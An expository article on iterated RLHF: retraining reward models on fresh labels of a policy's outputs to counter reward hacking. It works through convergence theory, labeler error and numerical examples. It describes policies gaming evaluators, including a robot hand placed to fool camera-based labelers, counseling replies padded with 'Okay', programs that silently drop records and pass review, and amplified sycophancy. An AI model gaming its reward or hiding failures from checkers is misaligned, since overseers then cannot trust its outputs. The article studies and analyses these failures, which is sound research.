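# Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs as a remedy for reward exploitation

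## How the retraining loop works and which errors it can correct

Iterated retraining is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers collect judgments about which of two outputs is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training often produces outputs that score well but are not good. A common remedy is to collect judgments on the new outputs, refit the reward model, train the language model again, and repeat the cycle.

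The remedy depends on the labeler who judges the policy's outputs, because the labeler can correct only the faults they notice. Almost anyone can judge a two-sentence summary of a short post, but language models now also write long proofs and large programs, which far fewer people can judge. It therefore matters whether the retraining cycle converges, and what it converges to when the labeler misses some faults.

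In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built on the judgments of clinical psychologists. Almost none of the replies opened with "Okay" early in training, but about 60% did by the end. The reward model's score was still rising, while results on a separate counseling benchmark fell. An exploit is a kind of output that the reward model scores higher than its true quality warrants.

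### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and developers sample outputs according to those probabilities. The reward model usually starts as a language model too, with an extra final layer added so that it maps a prompt and an output to a single number.

Labelers mostly compare outputs instead of grading them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is

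P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the chance that the labeler picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Chess uses the same principle, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If labelers pick A over B in 73 of 100 trials, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is one point. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a comparison teaches the reward model nothing about a feature that both outputs share. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even on easy pairs. This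 accounts for occasional errors but doesn't correct a mistake that labelers make every time.

### The KL penalty

Training the policy means drawing outputs from it, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, wrote the reward for an output y to a prompt x as

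reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the probability under the policy, π_ref the probability under the reference model, and β the weight of the charge. An output that the policy has made 100 times more probable costs 4.6β, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues ended at a KL divergence of 18 with β at 0.05, so it paid 0.9 points on average. A score gap of that size predicts a 71% preference, which is a substantial price.

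The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps it near the outputs on which the reward model was trained. It does not make the reward model's scores more accurate on outputs further from that training data.

### Why old labels misjudge new outputs

A reward model learns from the outputs of an earlier policy, and further training then shifts the policy away from those outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a simple case. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model then gives higher scores to longer answers, even those far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Training steers the policy toward those overlong answers.

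Even unlimited labels on the original policy's outputs may not prevent this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model of limited size cannot match the labeler on every output, so training favors accuracy on common outputs over accuracy on rare ones. The settings that best fit the first policy's outputs are therefore generally not the ones that best fit a later policy's outputs. This argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces the labeler perfectly. Without that assumption, unlimited data would in principle suffice, because a language model gives every output at least some tiny probability. But real datasets hold only thousands of comparisons, which will not include outputs that improbable.

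Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. Each comparison is weighted by how much more likely the policy has become to produce both of its outputs. If each output has become ten times as likely, the comparison counts 100 times as much. This improved their summarization and chatbot policies. But reweighting cannot provide judgments on kinds of output missing from the old data, and their guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows. They mention collecting new labels as the direct alternative but set it aside as slow and expensive.

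Overoptimization is training a policy against a reward model past the point where the model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asking human labelers to compare the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

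Human comparisons are too expensive for measuring such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, declared its scores to be the truth, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. This is the gold reward model, and many later experiments have copied the device. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, optimized policies against the small models, and checked what the gold model made of the results. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

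gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a governs the early gain, and b governs how soon the gain reverses. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons helped as well, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. As for the KL penalty, changing β only changed where along the curve training came to rest, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

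For quality to fall rather than level off, the score must contain something worse than random noise, such as errors that grow as outputs leave the range of the training data. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Some outputs then score highly by luck, but picking high scorers still raises quality. If quality and noise vary equally, each point gained in score brings half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to errors that grow outside the range of the training data.

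Their study described the effect of the amount of data only roughly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The rule closely fits the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the labeler. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies allowing twice the KL divergence but raises the gain by a factor of only about 1.4. However, the theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of which outputs are good. Iterated retraining deliberately breaks that assumption by drawing its pairs from a policy that earlier judgments have already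 shaped.

### The loop, step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set the procedure out as an algorithm. One round goes as follows.

1. Give the current policy a set of prompts and draw two outputs for each.
2. Show each pair to the labeler and record which output the labeler prefers.
3. Fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.
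4. Train the policy against the new reward model, with the KL penalty.
5. Return to the first step with the new policy.

Developers can carry out steps 3 and 4 in different ways. They can fit the reward model to the newest comparisons alone, to everything collected so far, or to a sample from each round. Using everything takes more computation each time, but it keeps the earlier corrections in the data. They can also start each round of policy training from the original model or the latest policy. Restarting from the original model discards both the bad behavior and the progress from earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy keeps the progress, but later training may be unable to undo some of the bad behavior.

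In one round of retraining on the counseling replies, 60% of which open with "Okay", about 48% of pairs would contain exactly one such reply if the two replies to each prompt are drawn independently. These pairs show whether labelers prefer the word, and they would have been rare before the policy was trained. If psychologists do not care about the word, they will choose the "Okay" reply about half the time, other things being equal, and the refitted reward model will stop rewarding it. But as Baldo and colleagues remark, a single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and the problem is that most replies do. A labeler who looks at one pair at a time cannot see that. Retraining would therefore remove the undeserved bonus without penalizing the repetition.

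How much should the loop help in general? Gao and colleagues worked out an estimate from their curve. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k rounds, each covering d/k, and suppose every fresh reward model starts the same curve over again with the same a and b. Adding up the k pieces gives

gold score = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

so k rounds beat a single round by b · d · log k. Four rounds, for instance, add about 1.4 · b · d. The extra gain comes entirely out of the b term, the part they link to outputs unlike the training data. The loss from ordinary noise stays where it was. Taken literally, the formula would also put the peak k times further out and make it k times as high, without limit, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues themselves expected the estimate to break down beyond some number of rounds, and they had not tested its assumptions.

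Iterated retraining always involves an explicit reward model, unlike direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives, which adjust the policy's probabilities on the comparisons themselves. Online versions of these direct methods also draw fresh pairs from the current policy and send them to a labeler, but they have no separate scoring model that can go out of date while the policy trains against it. Results for one scheme therefore need not carry over to the other. Dropping the reward model also doesn't eliminate overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have found the same rise and fall in direct methods, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes a reweighted form of DPO to counter it.

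### Where the loop came from

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, established the modern version of this loop on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. Policy training, labeling and reward fitting all ran at the same time, so the labels followed the policy as it changed. To test whether this mattered, the researchers also ran a version that gathered labels only at the beginning. Agents trained that way did poorly and sometimes behaved oddly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley almost indefinitely, because the reward model had captured only part of the game and training had maximized that part.

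In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the finished reward models from successful runs on nine games and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, because the new agents had reached loopholes that the old labels did not cover. When labeling continued during training, annotators could mark such behavior down as soon as it became common, and lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen labels. This is good evidence for the loop, although in most of these experiments a program with access to the true game reward did the labeling.

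Stiennon and colleagues applied a slower version of the procedure to longer text, sending labelers large batches of summaries and retraining on everything collected so far. By their published label counts, the training data grew from about 11,000 comparisons for the first reward model to about 65,000 for the fourth. In roughly half of the comparisons added for the fourth, both summaries came from policies trained with the third reward model. They admit they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample. Two years later Anthropic used the iterated approach for its assistant, and Wolf and colleagues report that it has since become common in industry.

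### Two kinds of error

The score of an output can be wrong for two separate reasons, and the difference between score and quality splits accordingly:

score − quality = (score − labeler's judgment) + (labeler's judgment − quality)

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels of the policy's new outputs reduces reward-model error but not labeler error, because the new labels come from the same labeler. A reward model that fits these labels better also reproduces the labeler's mistakes more faithfully.

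The overoptimized summaries reported by Stiennon and colleagues illustrate the first kind, exploits that labelers can recognize. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and continued with triple question marks and swearing. The same misspelled "stubbornly postponees" appeared in a summary about an employee who watched Netflix at work. The reward model scored this style highly, but any labeler who compares such a summary with a sensible one will mark it down. Enough of those judgments in the training data should teach the reward model to do the same.

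OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes an unrecognizable exploit, one that labelers still rate too highly when they see it. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which made it look as if it had a grip when it had none. This fooled the labelers, and another thousand labels from the same camera would have reinforced the error. OpenAI made the exploit recognizable by adding thick white lines to the picture so that the labelers could judge depth.

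Collecting more labels reduces some labeler error, because people are inconsistent and their inconsistencies average out. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labelers on the same pair, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the labelers share. The gold-model experiments cannot show this, because the gold model provides both the labels and the ground truth, so labeler error is zero by definition. Gao and colleagues list the omission of labeler error as the main limitation of their study.

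An earlier summarization project, which preceded the work of Stiennon and colleagues, had this kind of shared mistake. It collected labels online, while the policy trained, as the loop requires. The policy still ended up mostly copying sentences from the source text, because the labelers liked copied sentences. They rated the summaries highly, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues changed the labeling schedule and also worked more closely with the labelers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and tracked how often labelers and researchers agreed. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

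## Mathematical results: when repeated retraining settles down

Suppose for now that the labels are always correct. The reward model can still misjudge outputs unlike those it was trained on, and each round of policy training produces more such outputs. Repeated retraining might eventually yield a reward model that is accurate on the outputs of the policy trained against it, or each new policy might keep finding new exploits forever.

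### Stable points

The same problem arises wherever a predictive model changes the data on which developers later retrain it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general theory of such feedback. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Each round of retraining then picks

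θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

where the loss measures how badly the model fits. A reward model's loss is high when the Bradley-Terry formula gives a low probability to the choices that the labeler actually made.

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In their example, forecasting heads with probability 0.5 + θ makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. This forecast no longer matches the true probability, but it makes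 the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

By the same logic, the "optimal" reward model could be one whose policy writes outputs that are easy to score. Neither optimality nor stability measures whether the outputs are good. If retraining settles, it settles at a stable point. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such a point to an echo chamber, because the incoming data never contradict the model, even if a better one exists. In RLHF this affects underrated outputs most. If the reward model scores an exploit too highly, the policy produces more of it and the labeler sees it. But the policy produces less of a good kind of answer that the reward model underrates, so the labels that would correct the mistake may never be collected.

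### The convergence theorem

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions.

- Sensitivity: if two models' parameters lie a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε·d. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other.
- Strong convexity: as a function of the parameters, the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upward by at least γ in every direction.
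- Smoothness: the slope of the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.

If ε < γ/L, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. To see why, take two models that lie a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the two resulting losses differ by at most εL. In a bowl with curvature γ, a change of that size in the slope moves the lowest point by at most εL/γ. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most εL/γ apart, which is less than 1. Applied to any model and the stable point, this gives

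distance after k rounds ≤ (εL/γ)^k · distance at the start

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If the factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold.

The result can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the model predicts an outcome with a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. A version for finite samples guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable point. It requires ε < γ/(2L), half the earlier limit, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which makes it impractical for text.

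### Why small changes in reward can move the policy a long way

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply the theorem to iterated RLHF. The reward model replaces the bank's model, and the policy replaces the loan applicants who adjust their details to score well. D(θ) becomes the distribution of outputs from the policy trained against the reward model with parameters θ. If the three conditions held, the loop would converge at a linear rate to a reward model that its own policy no longer exploits. But they conclude that the sensitivity condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best policy.

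The convexity condition is doubtful too, because the loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped. Even for a simple reward model, adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction unless developers penalize large parameters.

The theorem gives conditions that guarantee convergence, but retraining may well converge without them, so none of this proves that the loop diverges. In the most robust setup that Wolf and colleagues tried, results improved from round to round, though by less each time.

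How far the policy moves depends on the KL penalty. Without one, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output. If one answer scores 1.00 and another 1.01, lowering the second score by 0.02 moves all the probability to the first answer. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy follows an exact formula, on which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, build their analysis:

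π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Suppose retraining changes every score by at most δ. The second term then changes by at most δ/β. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, so it grows or shrinks by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), and its logarithm also changes by at most δ/β. Each log-probability therefore changes by at most 2δ/β.

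Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that value, a change of 0.01 in the scores alters any output's probability by a factor of at most exp(0.4), or about 1.5, and a change of 0.1 alters it by a factor of at most about 55. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, which raises the limit for a change of 0.01 to exp(200), too large to restrict anything. In practice the policy may move less than these limits allow, since training stops after a fixed number of steps and only approximates the best policy.

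Raising β thus makes the policy less sensitive to the reward model, and a large enough β can satisfy the first condition, as long as small changes in the reward model's parameters never change a score by much. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for policies that alter their own environment, such as a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians behave. They use a quadratic penalty instead of a KL penalty and show that repeated retraining always converges to a stable policy if the penalty is strong enough. The strength their proof requires can be very large, because it includes the factor 1/(1 − g)^4, where g is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. This factor is 10,000 when g is 0.9. A strong penalty also limits what training can achieve, and in the extreme case the loop is stable only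 because the policy never moves away from the reference model.

### When the reward model is too simple

RLHF is easier than the bank's problem in one respect. A high interest rate changes whether the borrower defaults, but a reward model only changes which outputs appear, not which of two given outputs is better. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that changing only how often inputs appear does not change the best-fitting model, provided that the model can represent the right answer for every input and that every input remains possible. This is because a fully flexible model can choose its prediction for each input separately, and the best prediction for one input does not depend on how often that input appears. Given unlimited correct labels, a fully flexible reward model would therefore reach its stable point in a single round.

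Real reward models are less flexible, and the best fit then depends on whose outputs the labeler judged, as Ackermann and colleagues show.

A small example shows how this can keep the loop from settling. Suppose the best answers have 100 words and quality falls with the square of the distance from 100, so that an answer 20 words too long or too short loses 0.2 points. The reward model can learn only a straight line, so each extra word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The reference model's answer lengths are normally distributed, with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20.

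If the best answer length is 100 words and the current policy's answers average 110, correct labels favor shorter answers and the fitted line slopes downward. Optimizing against that line pushes the average below 100, so the next line slopes upward. With a least-squares fit to the newest labels, each round multiplies the average's deviation from 100 by −0.4/β, where β is the KL weight. At β = 0.8, the average length goes from 110 to 95, 102.5 and 98.75 words, and settles at 100. At β = 0.2, it goes from 110 to 80, 140 and 20, moving further from 100 each round. The labels are correct in both cases, so the difference is due only to the KL weight.

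Keeping the labels from every round stops the swings even at β = 0.2. The averages then run 110, 80, 110 and 100 and stay at 100, because the slope now reflects all the labels collected so far. But the line the loop settles on is flat, so the final reward model ignores length even though length affects quality. Ackermann and colleagues give a similar caveat about their reweighting method. It yields the most accurate reward model of its form for the current outputs, but that does not guarantee that the policy becomes optimal.

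### Why old labels need to stay in the data

A flexible reward model can also cycle between exploits if each round uses only the newest labels. Suppose that a plain answer is worth 1 point and that two exploits, A and B, are worth nothing. Developers train each new reward model from the same starting model, so it scores A at 3 and B at 2 until labels correct those scores. In each comparison, a labeler sees one output from the current policy and a plain answer from the original model. The labeler always prefers the plain answer to an exploit, and enough such labels lower that exploit's score to 0. With a weak KL penalty, the policy almost always produces the highest-scoring kind of output.

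| Round | Scores of plain, A, B (newest labels only) | Policy produces | Scores of plain, A, B (all labels) | Policy produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | A | 1, 3, 2 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2 | B | 1, 0, 2 | B |
| 3 | 1, 3, 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 | plain answers |
| 4 | 1, 0, 2 | B | 1, 0, 0 | plain answers |

If the reward model is trained on only the newest labels, the correction of A disappears from the data as soon as the policy switches to B, and the policy alternates between the two exploits forever. A policy that gave only plain answers would not last either, because its outputs would contain no examples of either exploit. If developers keep all the labels, the loop stops in the third round. With ten exploits, the loop would need up to ten rounds of corrections, or fewer if correcting one exploit also lowered the scores of similar ones.

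Robotics researchers met this difficulty earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns a task such as driving from an expert's recorded actions. The program's mistakes take it into situations the expert never got into, for which it has no examples. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Each round, it runs the current program, collects the expert's correct action for each situation that comes up, adds these to all earlier data, and trains the next program on the whole collection. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained programs performs well in the situations it brings about. This need not be the last one, so developers have to test them to find it.

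Keeping the data from every round is one way to obtain this guarantee, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that any "no-regret" method of learning from each new batch works. A method has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extended the approach to reinforcement learning.

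These papers concern policies, but their reasoning also applies to reward models. Each round's reward model can be tested on the next batch of labels, which come from the policy trained against it. If some single reward model would fit the labels of every round, a no-regret method's average error on these tests must shrink toward that model's error. So at least one round must produce a reward model that is nearly accurate on its own policy's outputs. This argument does not require that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy, the condition that iterated RLHF generally fails to meet. However, training on only the newest labels is not a no-regret method. In the table, each reward model trained this way overrates the next batch of outputs by two or three points, even though fixed scores of 1, 0 and 0 would have been right every time.

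Keeping old labels takes more computation, and it also slows convergence when the newest labels alone would have been enough. In the example of answer length at β = 0.8, training on only the newest labels halves the error each round, while training on the full collection reduces it more and more slowly. Hardt finds a similar slowdown in language models retrained on a growing pool of real and generated text.

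### The chance of missing a rare exploit

The alternating example assumed that the labels catch an exploit as soon as the policy produces it. With a limited number of labels, a rare exploit can be absent from the sample. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of the policy's outputs, the chance that 1,000 randomly drawn outputs contain no example of it is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. If each label compares two outputs from the policy, 1,000 labels cover 2,000 outputs, and the chance falls to 14%. A 95% chance of drawing at least one example takes about 3,000 outputs. These are realistic quantities for research, as Wolf and colleagues labeled pairs for 1,000 prompts per round. Among a hundred different exploits of this rarity, a sample of 1,000 outputs would on average miss 37. And a single example may not be enough to change the reward model's scores.

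What happens to a missed exploit depends on how much the reward model overrates it. Suppose the exploit makes up 0.1% of the reference model's outputs and scores 0.35 points more than ordinary answers. Under the formula for the best policy with β = 0.05, it becomes exp(7), or about 1,100, times more probable relative to those answers. It then accounts for about half of all outputs, so the next round of labels will almost certainly cover it. The loop therefore tends to correct strongly overrated exploits, but only after they have spread. If the developers stop after that round of policy training, the exploit stays in the finished model.

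Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple way to check for stability by collecting fresh data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better. For RLHF, this means labeling outputs of the final policy before releasing it. The check is worthwhile but has the same sampling problem. An exploit that remains in 0.1% of outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 outputs, and it could still matter in a product that gives millions of answers a day.

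### Guarantees for online RLHF

When the reward model underrates good answers, collecting more labels from the same policy does little to correct the error, because the policy rarely produces those answers. Guarantees that repeated retraining finds the best policy therefore need some assumption about exploration, which means deliberately sampling outputs that currently look worse.

Xiong and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a loop that fits a reward model to all the data so far and compares outputs from two policies. The first is the best policy according to the current reward model. The second can be the reference model if the initial dataset already covers the kinds of output that the best policy would produce. Otherwise, it should differ from the first policy where the data leave the reward model most uncertain, within a limit on the KL divergence. When the second policy is chosen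 this way, at least one round produces a policy whose score, including the KL penalty, is within a chosen distance e of the best possible. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly as d²/e², where d is the number of features the reward model uses to score outputs.

The proof works because a reward model with d features can encounter only a limited number of comparisons that the earlier data did not cover. Each one fixes the model's scores in a new direction, and their number is limited to roughly a multiple of d. The two exploits in the table led to two such comparisons. But the limit is high. With 1,000 features and a distance of 0.1, d²/e² is 100 million, before including the constants that the formula leaves out.

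The guarantee also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a true reward, so labeler error is zero. It also assumes that the reward model has the right features and can match that reward exactly, which excludes the straight-line example, and that each round of policy training finds the exact optimum. Uncertainty is also hard to measure, because no exact formula exists for large neural networks. Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as drawing several answers from the first policy and keeping the one with the highest score.

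Later work reduces the need for deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that with a KL penalty, developers can follow the current best estimate. The total regret, the shortfall from the best policy added up over T rounds, then grows only as log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million would double the bound. This is possible because the KL penalty stops the probability of any output the reference model can produce from falling to zero. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives every output at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model. That factor is about a third at β = 1, which leaves plenty of chance to discover a mistake, but about one in 500 million at β = 0.05, so an underrated answer could in practice vanish from the data.

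An initial dataset is unlikely to fill such gaps. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite measurements in which RLHF had made the policy's outputs, on average, more than exp(25), or about 70 billion, times as probable as under the original model. Labels on the original model's outputs would hardly ever cover them. Ye and colleagues also drop the Bradley-Terry assumption, since people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can represent, however many labels developers collect. Their method instead learns the probability that one output is preferred to another, and looks for a policy whose outputs are competitive with those of any other policy. They still assume that their model can represent the true preferences.

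## Mathematical results: what the loop converges to when the labeler is wrong

Suppose the labeler makes mistakes but conditions are otherwise ideal: labels are unlimited and cover every kind of output, the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current scores.

Write J(x, y) for the labeler's judgment of output y to prompt x, on the Bradley-Terry scale. With unlimited comparisons, the gap between any two fitted scores equals the gap in J. The reward model therefore matches J, apart from a constant, and the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty becomes

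π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(J(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is a stable point, because fresh labels from the same labeler lead back to J. If the loop converges under these conditions, it converges to this point, and the formula does not include true quality. If the labeler overrates an output by e points, the output's probability relative to correctly judged outputs is exp(e/β) times what it would be with a correct labeler. At β = 0.05, overrating an output by half a point multiplies its relative probability by exp(10), or about 22,000.

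### An example with three kinds of output

In an invented example, a model writes programs that process a file of records. One kind of program works and reports any records it could not read. A second kind prints a made-up result, which the labeler notices, so it is a recognizable exploit. A third kind silently drops the records it cannot read. The labeler likes it because it runs without error messages, so it is an unrecognizable exploit.

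| Kind of program | Share under reference model | True value | Labeler's score | First reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Made-up result | 9% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Silent dropping | 1% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In this example, β is 0.5 and each round of policy training restarts from the reference model. The first policy weights each share by exp(score/0.5), which gives 0.90 · exp(2) = 6.65 for honest programs, 0.09 · exp(6) = 36.31 for made-up results and 0.01 · exp(2) = 0.07 for silent dropping. These weights total 43.03, so only 15.5% of the first policy's programs are honest.

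The labeler marks down the made-up results, and the next reward model scores them at 0. Suppose the first batch of labels includes no silent programs, which make up only 0.2% of the outputs. Silent programs make up 1.1% of the second policy's outputs, and the next batch includes some.

| Round | Scores of honest, made-up, silent | Honest | Made-up | Silent | Labeler's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
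| 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 15.5% | 84.4% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 97.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.00 |
| 3 and later | 1, 0, 2 | 91.3% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 1.06 |

The loop has converged by the third round, and the reward model agrees with the labeler about everything. Retraining removed the recognizable exploit, which greatly improved on the first policy. But the last correction made the policy worse, because it taught the reward model the labeler's mistake. Developers who go by the labeler's ratings would see steady progress and have no reason to stop at the second round.

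How bad the stable point is depends on β. The next table compares this labeler with one who scores silent dropping correctly at 0.

| β | Final honest share, this labeler | This labeler's average rating | Final honest share, correct labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 93.8% | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 1.06 | 98.5% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 1.38 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.00 | almost 100% |

Weakening the penalty always helps when the labeler is correct, but with this labeler the honest share peaks near β = 0.91 and falls as β decreases further. Below about 0.46, the final policy is honest less often than the untrained reference model, which was honest 90% of the time. Another round of retraining does not reduce this problem, because the policy is now overoptimized against the labeler itself rather than a faulty copy of it. Developers also cannot find the best β by choosing the policy the labeler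 rates highest, because the ratings keep rising as the policy gets worse.

The loop settles at 91.3% only because the KL penalty always compares the policy with the original model. If developers instead make the settled policy the new reference and train again with β = 0.5, the two rounds together have the same effect as halving β, and the honest share drops to 62%. Two more rounds bring it to 18% and then 3%. The labeler prefers a silent program to an honest one only 73% of the time, but repeated training makes the policy write silent programs almost every time.

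On average, the labeler in this example scores exploits far below honest programs. Under the reference model, the two exploits together average 0.2 points, while the honest programs average 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why training can still make exploits more common. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result covers any behavior that an output either has or lacks. Training against a reward r makes the behavior more common exactly when exp(r/β) has a higher average among outputs with the behavior than among outputs without it. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing ordinary averages. When it is weak, the highest scores dominate, and a few greatly overrated outputs can outweigh many that the labeler marked down. At β = 0.25, the average of exp(J/β) is about 55 for the honest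 programs and 299 for the exploits, although nine in ten of those exploits are made-up results that the labeler rates at zero.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, describes the same outcome in general terms: the policy and its evaluator often converge on shared blind spots. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, but the formula shows that agreement between the reward model and the labeler is not evidence against it.

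### Random and systematic errors

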